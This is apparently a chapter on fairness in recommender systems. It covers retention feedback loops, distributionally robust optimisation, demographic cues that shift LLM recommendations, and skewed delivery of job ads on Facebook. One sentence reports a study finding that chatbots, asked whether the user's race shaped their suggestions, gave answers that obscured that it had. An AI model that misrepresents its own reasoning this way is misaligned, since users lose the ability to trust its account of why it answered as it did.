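At first the imbalance grows by about 10% a round. To derive this, let the groups have 1,000 + *d* and 1,000 − *d* members, so that training sets *θ* to *d*/1,000. When *d* is small, the larger group's loss is about 1 − 2*θ*, and the share that stays is about e⁻¹ · (1 + 2*θ*). The group itself is larger than 1,000 by a factor of 1 + *θ*. The number who stay is the product of the two:

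1,000 · e⁻¹ · (1 + *θ*)(1 + 2*θ*) ≈ 368 · (1 + 3*θ*)

The new surplus is 368 · 3*θ*, which is 3/e (about 1.10) times the old surplus. One third of it comes from people who were already there, and two thirds come from the better service they now get.

Hashimoto and colleagues give a general condition for *k* groups of equal size with equal losses. Equal service is unstable if

largest eigenvalue of **G** **H**⁻¹ **G**ᵀ > *k* · (1 − ν) / (−ν′)

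**G** contains the slope of each group's loss with respect to *θ*, and **H** is the Hessian (the second derivative) of the average loss. ν is the share of people who stay when the loss is at its current level, and ν′ is how fast that share changes as the loss rises. The left side measures how strongly a change in the mix of users alters the groups' losses, and the right side measures how much of that effect the population can absorb.

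In the example, the slopes at *θ* = 0 are 2 and −2, and the Hessian is 2, so its inverse is 1/2. The left side is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. (The paper gives the Hessian itself as 1/2, but its result of 4 is correct.) The right side is 2(1 − e⁻¹)/e⁻¹ = 2(e − 1) ≈ 3.44. Because 4 exceeds 3.44, equal service is unstable. The inequality simplifies to 3 > e, the same condition as in the derivation above.

If the process continues, *θ* approaches 1. The musical fans never vanish, because 632 new ones arrive each round, but about 98% of them leave after one try. A company could easily miss this because its total number of users rises from 2,000 to 2,177 in the first ten rounds, as the growing group gains more people than the shrinking one loses. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness can improve a platform's performance in the long run, partly by keeping users. That may be true on some services,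 but in this example the company would have more users under the unequal outcome.

The instability depends on how readily people leave. If they left more readily, with retention of exp(−2 × loss), only 14% would stay at a loss of 1. A small imbalance would then shrink by about a third each round, because newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, would outweigh it. Hashimoto and colleagues show that with absolute instead of squared error, no retention function can make equal service stable. Training then picks the median, so 1,001 war-film fans and 999 musical fans are enough to move the model straight to +1.

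The example also depends on using a single *θ* for all users. If the recommender could set *θ* separately for each group, both losses would fall to zero and nobody would leave. The retention loop therefore does the most damage when a model has too little capacity to fit every group well, and adapting more closely to individuals would weaken the loop.

There is some evidence that badly served people leave. Shashidhar and colleagues found a higher departure rate among music listeners with niche tastes, but they did not track how those departures affected later versions of the model. Leaving is also less of a loss for people who have a better alternative. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a simulation by Buhayh and colleagues in which people could switch to a recommender specialising in a single niche genre, and those with niche tastes benefited.

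Groups can drift apart in size even without retraining. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with 495 users in one group and 505 in the other. Members of the smaller group have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation and members of the larger group 50%, because the larger group is slightly more interested in the platform's content. Anyone who gets no recommendation leaves and is replaced by a newcomer. Newcomers join each group in proportion to its current share of users, so the smaller group gets 49.5% of them at first. If every user has one turn per round, the smaller group falls to 470 on average after one round and to about 263 after ten. The arrivals speed up the drift here, whereas the equal arrivals in Hashimoto and colleagues' example slow it. The drift in a real service therefore depends a good deal on whether new users come through friends of current users or from the general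 public.

When users leave, they can also distort measured quality. Suppose half of a group get lists that score 0.4 and the other half get lists that score 0, so the group's average is 0.2. If the second half leave, the average doubles to 0.4 although nobody's recommendations have improved. A service that compares groups by quality alone would record this as progress, so it also needs to track retention in each group.

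### Fairness rules that make departures worse

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) show in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that whether a fairness rule stops the drift depends on the rule. They studied a system that makes a yes-or-no decision about each person, minimises the average loss under a fairness rule, and then loses some of its users. They proved that, under fairly broad conditions, once a group's share of the users starts to fall, it keeps falling.

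Three common rules do not prevent this. The first applies the same cut-off score to both groups. The second requires equal false positive rates, meaning that people who should get a "no" are equally likely to get a "yes" by mistake, whichever group they belong to. The third, a form of independence, requires both groups to get a "yes" equally often. Each rule still allows one group to have a higher loss, and training favours the larger group. In simulations with these rules, one group came to dominate the system even in cases where the other supplied more of the new users.

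If people leave because of errors, equalising the groups' losses means that the same share of each group leaves each round, and the groups' sizes settle at the ratio in which new members arrive. If people leave for another reason, such as a rejected loan application, the rule has to equalise that instead. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies often do not know why people leave.

Keeping group sizes in proportion is a weak goal on its own, however. If two groups both have a loss of 4, each will lose 98% of its members every round, but their relative sizes will not change. A system could therefore meet this goal by levelling down, which means making the better-served group worse off. The result is most useful as a warning about independence, because a system can meet that criterion at every audit while the group the criterion is meant to protect gradually leaves.

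### Distributionally robust optimisation

Equalising losses between groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and many services do not have this information. Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which gives more weight to people with high losses, regardless of their group.

Average-loss training counts every data point equally. DRO considers many reweighted versions of the data, with a limit on how unequal the weights may be, and minimises the average loss in the worst of them. If the limit allows all the weight to fall on any group with at least 20% of the users, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the average loss of any such group. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore lowers the maximum possible average loss for each of these groups. Developers have to choose the smallest share they want to protect, but they don't need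 to identify the groups. Hashimoto and colleagues connect the method to Rawls, whose idea is also the basis for worst-group quality.

In practice, the calculation reduces to a simple change in what training minimises:

mean of [max(loss − *η*, 0)]²

Losses below the threshold *η* are ignored, and losses above it count by the square of the excess, so large ones dominate. In the example with 1,100 war-film fans and 900 musical fans, a threshold of 0.9 excludes the war-film fans' loss of 0.81 at *θ* = 0.1. Only the musical fans' loss then counts, so training moves *θ* back towards 0, and it settles at about 0.005. The imbalance now shrinks, to about 1,040 war-film fans and 960 musical fans in the next round and 1,016 and 984 in the one after. Recommendations get worse for the war-film fans, whose loss rises from 0.81 to 0.99, while the musical fans' loss falls from 1.21 to 1.01.

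The researchers also simulated a classification task with two groups of 1,000 users, where a single rule could serve both groups well. Under average-loss training, random fluctuations caused one group to fall behind, and in most runs that group's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%, and it was still 75% for a group that made up only 1% of users.

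They then tested the method with people using a keyboard that suggests the next word. The training data were 366,361 tweets, which an earlier project had sorted by dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They trained five models in the ordinary way and five with DRO, with African-American English making up between 10% and 90% of the tweets. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked each to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects. Afterwards each person rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. There were 50 people for each combination of model and dialect, or 1,000 responses in total.

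For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English. Participants' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so part of the gain may come from a mismatch between the training loss and what people like about autocomplete.

These figures describe a single session. "Retention" here means the share of people who said they would continue, and the participants did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing. The researchers did not retrain the models on the people who stayed. Instead, they estimated satisfaction and retention for the mixes of tweets they had not tested, then used the estimates in their population equations to project how many users each group would have in later rounds. The experiment is good evidence that DRO can improve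 service for a minority without using group labels, but the evidence for a long-term benefit comes from the simulation.

DRO can also give extra weight to the wrong people. A film account that three flatmates share may be unpredictable under any model, so its loss stays high and it keeps receiving weight that could have gone to a real minority. An attacker could create such accounts deliberately. Extra weight can also go to a few members with very high losses in a group that does well on average. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noise and manipulation weaken the method's guarantee considerably, and leave open whether an algorithm can resist bad data while protecting unknown groups.

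Later work on recommenders narrows the range of worst cases. *Temporally and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2023) explains that ordinary DRO can be too pessimistic, because implausible versions of the data may dominate the calculation. A variant called Group-DRO optimizes for the worst case among groups instead of individual data points, but it requires the groups to be defined in advance. *Debiasing Sequential Recommenders through Distributionally Robust Optimization over System Exposure* (2023) applies DRO to the profile loop. It treats the log as a distorted record of what people want, and uses what the system showed them to determine which alternative versions of their preferences are plausible.

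Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions. The people with the highest prediction losses may not be the ones who have suffered discrimination, and better predictions for them do not in themselves satisfy a law that protects women or older applicants. Similar caution seems sensible for job recommendations, because a loss based on predicting clicks does not measure which vacancies the site shows to whom.

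## Recommendations that change when a language model is told who the user is

A matrix factorisation model learns about women or older people only from the behaviour of those who use the service. A language model also learns from a large amount of text about such groups. It can therefore associate the word "female" with certain films before it processes any viewing records, and apply that association to any user whose prompt contains the word.

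In the simplest arrangement, the service sends the model a prompt containing the user's recent history and an instruction to recommend more titles. The model writes the list one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the whole prompt and the titles already written. A fact about the user can therefore change the list even if no instruction refers to it. An identity cue is information that states or suggests a user's group. It may come from an account record, a name or occupation in a profile, or the way the user writes.

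### One added sentence

Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, tested the effect of a cue with pairs of prompts like this one:

| Part of the prompt | Without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the user | None | "The user's profile: gender is female." |
| Instruction | A request for films that suit the viewer, judging by the history | The same |
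| History | 25 films | The same 25 films |
| Request | 30 new films | The same |

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Qwen3-8B on up to 600 users from each of MovieLens and Last.fm. The added sentence gave the user's recorded gender, age group or both. Language models often change their answers when a request is reworded, so the researchers also tried three rewordings of the instruction that contained no personal information.

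Their first measure, Drift, compares the top 20 titles on two lists. If *X*_d is the number of titles that the top *d* places of both lists share, then

Drift = 1 − [ (0.1/0.9) · Σ (*X*_d/*d*) · 0.9^d + (*X*₂₀/20) · 0.9²⁰ ]

where the sum runs from *d* = 1 to 20. Identical lists score 0 and lists with nothing in common score 1. Changes near the top count most. Replacing only the first title gives a Drift of 0.26, while replacing only the twentieth gives 0.007.

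The second measure, SliceShift, shows the direction of the change. Suppose a film's popularity is 0.55 among women and 0.45 among all users, where the most popular film in each group scores 1. Its excess popularity among women is 0.10. SliceShift is the average excess popularity of the list with the cue, minus that of the list without it. A positive value means the cue moved the list towards items that are more popular in the named group than among all users.

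| Data | Model | Drift after rewording | Drift after adding a cue | SliceShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.060 |
| Films | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.464 | 0.526 | 0.055 |
| Films | Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.522 | 0.058 |
| Music | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.611 | 0.638 | 0.068 |
| Music | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.583 | 0.616 | 0.061 |
| Music | Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 0.624 | 0.065 |

Rewording the instruction changed the lists almost as much as stating the user's gender or age. A researcher who compared only the lists with and without a cue would therefore have attributed much ordinary variation to the cue. The direction of the change is better evidence of a demographic effect, since SliceShift was positive in all six settings. Replacing 12 of the 20 films with others whose excess popularity was 0.10 higher would produce a SliceShift of 0.06.

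Gan and Dong did not compare the accuracy of the lists with and without the cue, so their results don't show whether women liked the recommendations less when the lists included more of women's usual films.

They also propose a correction, PromptShift, which reorders the model's 30 suggestions before the service shows the top 20. It leaves the first five in place and gives each of the others a score:

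score = *α* · *r* + (1 − *α*) · (1 − *φ*)

Here *r* is higher for titles the model ranked early, and *φ* is the title's popularity in the user's group. The weight *α* lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and is higher for users whose history contains many of the group's popular titles, so the correction mostly affects users whose tastes are unusual for their group.

On average over the six settings, PromptShift reduced SliceShift from 0.061 to 0.023 and Drift from 0.583 to 0.542. Rewording alone produced a similar Drift of 0.530. The share of users with at least one wanted item in their top 20 rose from 84.2% to 88.5%, while NDCG fell slightly, from 0.496 to 0.487. Penalising titles that were popular with all users worked much worse, leaving SliceShift at 0.065 and cutting the share of users with a wanted item to 74.2%.

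Operators who know that their prompts include a sentence saying who the user is could delete it. That would be easier than reordering every list, but it would not remove cues that the model picks up from the rest of the prompt.

### Cues that users give without meaning to

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven chatbots to recommend American universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. They used about 120,000 artificial requests that revealed the user's race to varying degrees. Some stated it outright. Others mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, or used features of a dialect. The researchers then looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place in government statistics.

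Recommendations changed most when users stated their race. When users asked the chatbot to keep in mind that they were Black, it recommended neighbourhoods with considerably more Black residents. Mentioning activities and organisations associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect. Dialect had a minimal effect that was only sometimes statistically significant. When users asked whether their race had influenced the recommendations, the chatbots' answers tended to obscure that it had.

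The explanations also differed between groups. When requests differed only in dialect, the explanations for Black users mentioned subway and bus connections, while those for Asian users mentioned access by car. This is harder to defend as personalisation than giving a list of historically Black universities to a student who has asked for race to be taken into account. The student may well want that list, but nothing in the requests that differed in dialect suggested a preference for buses.

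Leaving race out did not make the recommendations neutral, because users who revealed nothing got lists close to those for White users. Other users had to disclose more to get a list that reflected their group. However, the study measured the racial make-up of the recommended places, not whether users would have been happier there. A Black student who mainly wants a good engineering course is not necessarily better served by a university with more Black students.

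Some models also recommended a very narrow range of neighbourhoods. For users who said they were Black, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended were home to only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, compared with over 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared ways of conveying the same identity, including names, earlier conversation and explicit statements, and found that they led to different answers. The models did not seem to treat a name as equivalent to a direct description of the person, so tests that add a sentence such as "gender is female" are a poor guide to how a model responds when it has only a name. In one comparison, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher on average for older people, and their advice on whether to see a doctor also varied with age.

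### What training on viewing histories changes

The models in the experiments above had no special training for recommendation, but Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) trained Llama-3-8B for the task in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, published in November. They used 99,900 examples from the histories of 4,995 MovieLens users. Each example showed the model some films a person had liked and asked for the ones they liked next. None stated the user's gender or age. The researchers restricted the output to titles in the catalogue and varied the training data in three ways.

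The researchers first changed the format of the titles, moving the article to the front where MovieLens has "Matrix, The". The hit rate, the share of users whose one hidden film appeared among ten recommendations, fell from 12.47% to 10.67%. One possible reason is that the model generates titles from left to right. In the changed format, 18.4% of the catalogue starts with the same token, so that token does little to narrow down the film.

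The second change was to balance the data so that men and women, or people under and over 35, supplied equal numbers of examples. The third was to add 7,683 questions and answers about the films' genres and plots. The table gives the difference in hit rate between groups, in percentage points, and the overlap between lists made with and without a demographic cue. Overlap is the number of films on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

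| Training data | Hit rate | Gender gap | Age gap | Overlap, gender cue | Overlap, age cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original titles | 12.47% | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.831 | 0.820 |
| Balanced by gender | 11.32% | 1.21 | – | 0.824 | – |
| Balanced by age | 12.39% | – | 0.38 | – | 0.831 |
| With film knowledge | 12.24% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.827 | 0.820 |

An overlap of 0.83 means that about nine of the ten films stayed the same when the prompt stated the user's gender. The lists were far more stable than those in Gan and Dong's experiment, probably in part because this model had learned to recommend from histories alone. Rewording the instruction changed the lists more than stating the gender did. In a version trained with the changed titles, the overlap between differently worded requests was 0.75.

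Balancing the training data by gender appears to have backfired, which is surprising if women's results suffer because men dominate that data. But there were only 1,375 women, so balancing meant taking about 36 examples from each woman, compared with 14 from each man. More examples from the same people probably add less than examples from new people.

The differences in the gaps are also too small to support firm conclusions. With one hidden film per user, chance would typically move the gap between men and women by about one percentage point, and the gap between age groups by nearly as much. All the gaps in the table are compatible with equal service. The researchers also trained each version only once. The experiment is evidence that demographic cues can have a fairly small effect on a trained recommender, but it is weaker evidence that any of these changes makes a recommender fairer.

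### What a changed list proves

One way to test fairness is to count any change in the list as a fault, as Jizhi Zhang and colleagues did in their 2023 benchmark FaiRLLM. It gives the model a neutral prompt and prompts that mention a sensitive attribute, then measures how similar each group's lists are to the neutral ones. The difference in similarity between the most and least similar groups is called SNSR, and the standard deviation across groups is called SNSV.

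Sah, Lian and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*. Their prompts asked for 25 songs or films for a fan of a named artist or director, first with no demographic description (the neutral list) and then with one of 31 descriptions. For films, the overlap with the neutral list differed by 0.26 between the most and least affected religions, but by only 0.03 between men and women. For music, the differences were 0.35 and 0.04.

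Sah and colleagues also added personality descriptions to the prompts and proposed a score for how evenly the model responds to them:

PAFS = 1 − average of |similarity for one description − average similarity|

If the lists for three descriptions have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to the neutral list, the average distance from the mean is 0.067 and the score is 0.933. In results based on this score, the spread between demographic groups was about 0.03 for all eight attributes, including religion and gender.

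The score can be high even when personality has a large influence. If every description produced a completely different list, all the similarities would be 0 and the score would be a perfect 1. SNSR and SNSV have the same weakness, because they measure how evenly the groups' lists change rather than how much. Sah and colleagues also had no listening histories to check the recommendations against, so the experiment can't show whether describing someone's personality gets them better songs.

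Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024) argue in *CFaiRLLM* that a changed list is not unfair in itself. In one of their examples, stating that the user is female changes most of the list, but both versions contain two films she likes, so comparing the lists alone would flag a harmless change. In another, describing her as a teenage girl produces a list that closely resembles the neutral one, so the same comparison would miss that it contains none of the films she likes, while the neutral list contains two.

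The test uses held-out data to remove from both lists every title the user did not want, then measures how much the remaining titles overlap. The table gives results for a sample of 150 MovieLens users, with ten of each user's top-rated films in the prompt.

| Titles compared | Overlap for men | Overlap for women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommended films | 0.676 | 0.613 | 0.064 |
| Only films the user wanted | 0.068 | 0.053 | 0.015 |

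Deldjoo and Di Noia conclude that there is less unfairness when users' preferences are taken into account. But the overlaps in the second row are about a tenth of those in the first, so we would expect smaller differences. As a share of the men's score, the difference rises from 9% in the first row to 22% in the second. When the prompt contained ten randomly chosen films instead, even the absolute difference was larger for wanted films (0.021) than for all films (0.001).

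The test also still compares lists. If the neutral list contains two films a woman likes and the other list contains two different films she likes, the overlap is zero although both lists serve her equally well. It would be simpler to calculate NDCG for each list and see whether the cue lowers it more for some groups than for others. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* describes measures of this kind as comparisons of benefit, and *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness* (2024) argues for checking recommendations against users' known preferences.

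### Short and long histories

Which test is better depends largely on how much the service already knows about the user. Suppose a film service has equal numbers of men and women. Of these, 60% of the women and 30% of the men prefer musicals to war films, and the rest prefer war films. Mia has just joined and has no viewing history.

If the service doesn't know a user's gender, its best guess is war films, which 55% of all users prefer. This guess is right for 70% of men but only 40% of women. A service that knows users' gender can recommend musicals to women and be right for 60% of them, without changing anything for men. The gap falls from 30 percentage points to 10. A ban on changing recommendations based on gender would prevent this improvement. But the 40% of women who prefer war films now get a worse first list because of what other women like.

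Now suppose Mia has watched eight war films and two musicals, and that people choose their preferred kind of film 80% of the time. Each war film multiplies the odds that she prefers war films by 4 (0.8/0.2), and each musical divides them by 4. The odds are therefore

(40/60) · 4⁶ ≈ 2,731 to 1 if the service knows she is a woman

(55/45) · 4⁶ ≈ 5,006 to 1 if it does not

War films are the best recommendation in both cases. If a model now offers Mia musicals because the prompt calls her female, it is giving a stereotype more weight than her own behaviour. For someone with a long history, a large change in recommendations is therefore good evidence of a fault, even without a separate check of preferences.

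Checking recommendations against the user's preferences gives the right answer in both cases, but it is hardest when the user has little history, which is when the cue matters most. If someone has watched only three films, there is almost nothing to hold out for a test. Researchers could instead take people with long histories, give the model only their first few films, and check its recommendations against the rest. Even then, the record may reflect what the service showed each group. For jobs and housing, matching past behaviour is not enough, and there is a stronger case for requiring recommendations to be independent of the user's group.

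Some evidence suggests that longer histories weaken the effect of a cue. Deldjoo and Di Noia put 5, 10 or 15 films in the prompt, and the lists with and without a cue became more alike as the number rose. The difference between groups shrank less steadily and was often smallest with ten films. In Gan and Dong's experiment, however, every user had 25 items in the prompt and the cue still moved the lists towards the group's favourites. That shift is harder to defend as a sensible guess about a stranger. It might still be partly justified, because real people's tastes have many more dimensions than Mia's, and 25 films may not show whether they would like genres they have never tried.

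### Asking the model to be fair

Users cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can add an instruction to their request. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested such instructions in March on three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), using the histories of 300 job-seekers and 300 news readers. Each prompt listed ten items from a user's history and asked for five recommendations, either for "this user" or for someone identified by a pronoun or social role, such as "her" or "a senior citizen".

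The researchers paired each person's history with every label, so most of the role labels were presumably false. The experiment therefore tested whether a label can override the evidence in a history, and sometimes it did. The researchers scored accuracy by how close the recommendations were in meaning to the jobs people had applied for. With the ordinary prompt, Mistral scored 0.393 for "this user" and 0.324 for "a parent of young children". Pronouns made almost no difference to accuracy on jobs.

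The researchers tried three prompts to reduce bias. In the first, they described the model as an unbiased recommender that does not discriminate. In the second, they asked it to reflect on possible biases and keep its recommendations fair to every group. In the third, they named the attribute to be careful about, such as gender. Asking the model to reflect produced the largest improvement the paper reports, a 74% reduction in LLaMA's SNSV for job recommendations across age-related roles, from 0.208 to 0.054.

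SNSV here is the standard deviation of the roles' overlap with the neutral list. If the overlaps for four roles are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, SNSV is 0.224. If all four are 0.1, it is 0, even though every role gets a list almost entirely different from the neutral one. With news, the lists with and without a role had almost nothing in common, so SNSV across age-related roles was at most 0.004 with every model and prompt. The 74% therefore means that the roles' lists differed from the neutral list by more similar amounts, not that 74% of the bias disappeared.

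The instruction also made the results less equal across pronouns for all three models, on the same measure and job data. SNSV rose from 0.034 to 0.050 for LLaMA, from 0.026 to 0.071 for Gemma and from 0.047 to 0.053 for Mistral. Some of the gain in fairness also came with less accurate recommendations from LLaMA for "a senior citizen". Their score fell from 0.413 to either 0.357 or 0.263. The new score is uncertain because the paper's text and table match the columns to the instructions differently.

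Naming the attribute in the prompt sometimes made the recommendations reflect it. When the prompt warned against gender bias and referred to the user as "her", the models recommended more news about women's achievements and women's sport. Recommendations for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same. A woman who reads about football transfers and interest rates would therefore get recommendations influenced by her pronoun because she had asked the model to avoid gender bias.

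### Assistants that remember the user

Many assistants now store facts about a user and add them to later prompts, so a single mention of a second job or a religion can affect conversations months later. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether these stored facts make an assistant work worse for some people. In their main test, the assistant judges how a person in a short scenario is likely to feel, for example someone who unexpectedly gets a promotion. They did not test recommendations of films or products.

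The person in the scenario is not the user, so the correct answer does not depend on who is asking. Nine reviewers checked the questions, and the researchers dropped nine of the original 42 because the answers might reasonably vary with a person's background. The strict rule against any change makes sense here because there are no personal preferences for the model to adapt to.

The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 user profiles. One version gave the user advantages such as money and useful connections, and the other gave the same user obstacles and few resources. They tested 15 models with each version and with no profile. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

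| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six of the 15 models did significantly better for advantaged users, one (Qwen2.5 7B) did better for disadvantaged users, and the other eight showed no significant difference. An irrelevant memory made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers worse for both groups, and somewhat more so for disadvantaged users. The difference between the groups was much smaller than the harm from having any profile.

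In a second test, the models had to advise users who described their own anger, sadness or fear. Judged by experts' rankings of the possible responses, Claude 3.7 gave women and non-binary people worse advice than it gave men, while a version of Qwen 3 4B gave them better advice. Because the direction of bias differed between models, a company would have to test its own assistant. All these models have since been superseded, and the results do not establish how large the differences are in current assistants.

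The researchers also trained two very small models to ignore irrelevant profiles, using 500 pairs of a good and a bad answer. For Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on the emotion test rose from 53.3% to 63.7%, and the gap between user groups went from 5.5 points in favour of advantaged users to 2.3 points in favour of disadvantaged users. For Qwen-3-1.7B, the gap fell from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions. This kind of training suits questions whose answers are the same for everyone. Recommending films or jobs is harder, because the assistant has to use stored information about the person's tastes and experience without giving too much weight to the rest of the profile.

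## Job and housing advertisements shown to different groups

An advertising platform can show a job advertisement mostly to men even when the employer asks it to reach everyone and the text never mentions gender. The advertiser chooses who may see an advertisement (targeting), and the platform's recommender then selects which of those people see it (delivery). Early concern was mostly about targeting. As Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) recount in *Discrimination through optimization*, ProPublica reporters placed housing advertisements on Facebook in 2016 that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". Facebook later agreed to stop housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting by age or gender, but such rules do not affect delivery.

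### How an auction can split an audience

When a page has room for an advertisement, the platform holds an instant auction among all the advertisers who want to reach that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses to pick the winner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

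The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The platform estimates it from past behaviour. Advertisers usually set a budget and let the platform bid for them.

Suppose a haulage firm wants to show a job advertisement for lorry drivers to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each of whom will see only one advertisement. The firm bids $1 per click. If the platform predicts that 2% of the men and 1.5% of the women will click, then, ignoring quality, the advertisement is worth 2 cents in an auction for a man and 1.5 cents in an auction for a woman. It wins whenever the best rival advertisement is worth less. The table shows how many people it reaches under different conditions, with values in cents.

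| Situation | Value, men | Value, women | Best rival, men | Best rival, women | Men reached | Women reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No differences | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 500 | 500 |
| Women less likely to click | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 500 | 375 |
| The same, with identical rivals | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Women cost more | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 5 | 500 | 400 |
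| Women cost more and click more | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 5 | 500 | 440 |

Where the table gives a range, the best rival is equally likely to be worth any amount within it. If every rival is worth 1.8 cents, a modest difference in predicted interest keeps the advertisement from all 1,000 women. The platform then collects no clicks from women, so it can't discover that it has underestimated their interest unless it sometimes shows the advertisement to people it expects won't click.

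Women can also see fewer job and housing advertisements because other advertisers will pay more to reach them. If shops push up the price of advertising to women, an employer or landlord reaches fewer women than men, even when women are more likely to click.

### A careers advertisement in 191 countries

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) reports a pattern like the one in the last row of the table. Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook advertisement for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, with separate campaigns in 191 countries, all targeting men and women over 18. Facebook showed the advertisement about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, a difference of 28%. Among people aged 35 to 44, the difference was 45%.

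Women who saw the advertisement were more likely to click on it (0.167% of views, against 0.131% for men). Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men, and the gap in how often men and women were shown the advertisement was no smaller in countries with better education or more equal treatment for women. But Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more per click for women, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents. In data from an online retailer, women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to put something in their basket, which may explain the higher price.

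The click rates are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only the people Facebook showed the advertisement to. If it costs more to advertise to women, the advertisement will tend to win auctions only for women who seem especially likely to click. Women's click rate could then be higher than men's even if women in general were no more interested. Lambrecht and Tucker also could not observe the auctions, and they call their evidence on prices suggestive.

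Men also saw the advertisement more often on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram. The difference was largest on Instagram, with 9,595 views by men and 1,560 by women, but men were also more likely to click there.

An advertiser whose job advertisement reaches fewer women than men might try to correct this by paying for a separate campaign aimed at women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, Facebook rejected the advertisement because its anti-discrimination rules did not allow job advertisements aimed at one gender.

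### How the content of an advertisement affects delivery

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements to separate the effect of price from that of content. To test price, they ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones, which supports the idea that women cost more to reach.

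The researchers then kept the budget and target audience the same and varied the advertisement's content. An advertisement for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female. The picture had the largest effect on who saw the advertisement. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

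To find out whether Facebook was classifying the pictures automatically, the researchers made some of them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but software could still read the image data. In a test on users across the US, stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience that was nearly 60% male, compared with about 45% for feminine ones. The invisible versions produced almost the same split as the visible ones. Viewers couldn't react to pictures they couldn't see, so the difference must have come from Facebook's own predictions.

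The researchers also advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures, targeting the same audience at the same time. The people who saw the ads for timber industry jobs were 90% male and 72% white. Those who saw the ads for supermarket cashier jobs were 85% female, and those who saw the ads for taxi jobs were 75% Black. Facebook does not report race, so the researchers built their target audience from North Carolina voter records, choosing only white voters in some areas and only Black voters in others, and inferred each viewer's race from location.

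For housing, the share of Black users in the audience ranged from 51% to 72%, depending on the advertisement. A baseline advertisement that simply linked to Google also reached an audience that was about 72% Black. One group may have more active Facebook users, so a lopsided audience alone doesn't prove that delivery was skewed. The evidence comes from differences in audience between advertisements running at the same time. The researchers ran their own advertisements, so the percentages don't measure how skewed delivery was for real employers and landlords.

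### Separating qualifications from gender

A platform could reply that its predictions reflect qualifications, since more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this defence with pairs of vacancies that required similar qualifications but were at employers or in industries with different proportions of women.

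| Job | Fewer women | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith, a car dealer (18% in the industry) | Reeds, a jeweller (62% in the industry) |

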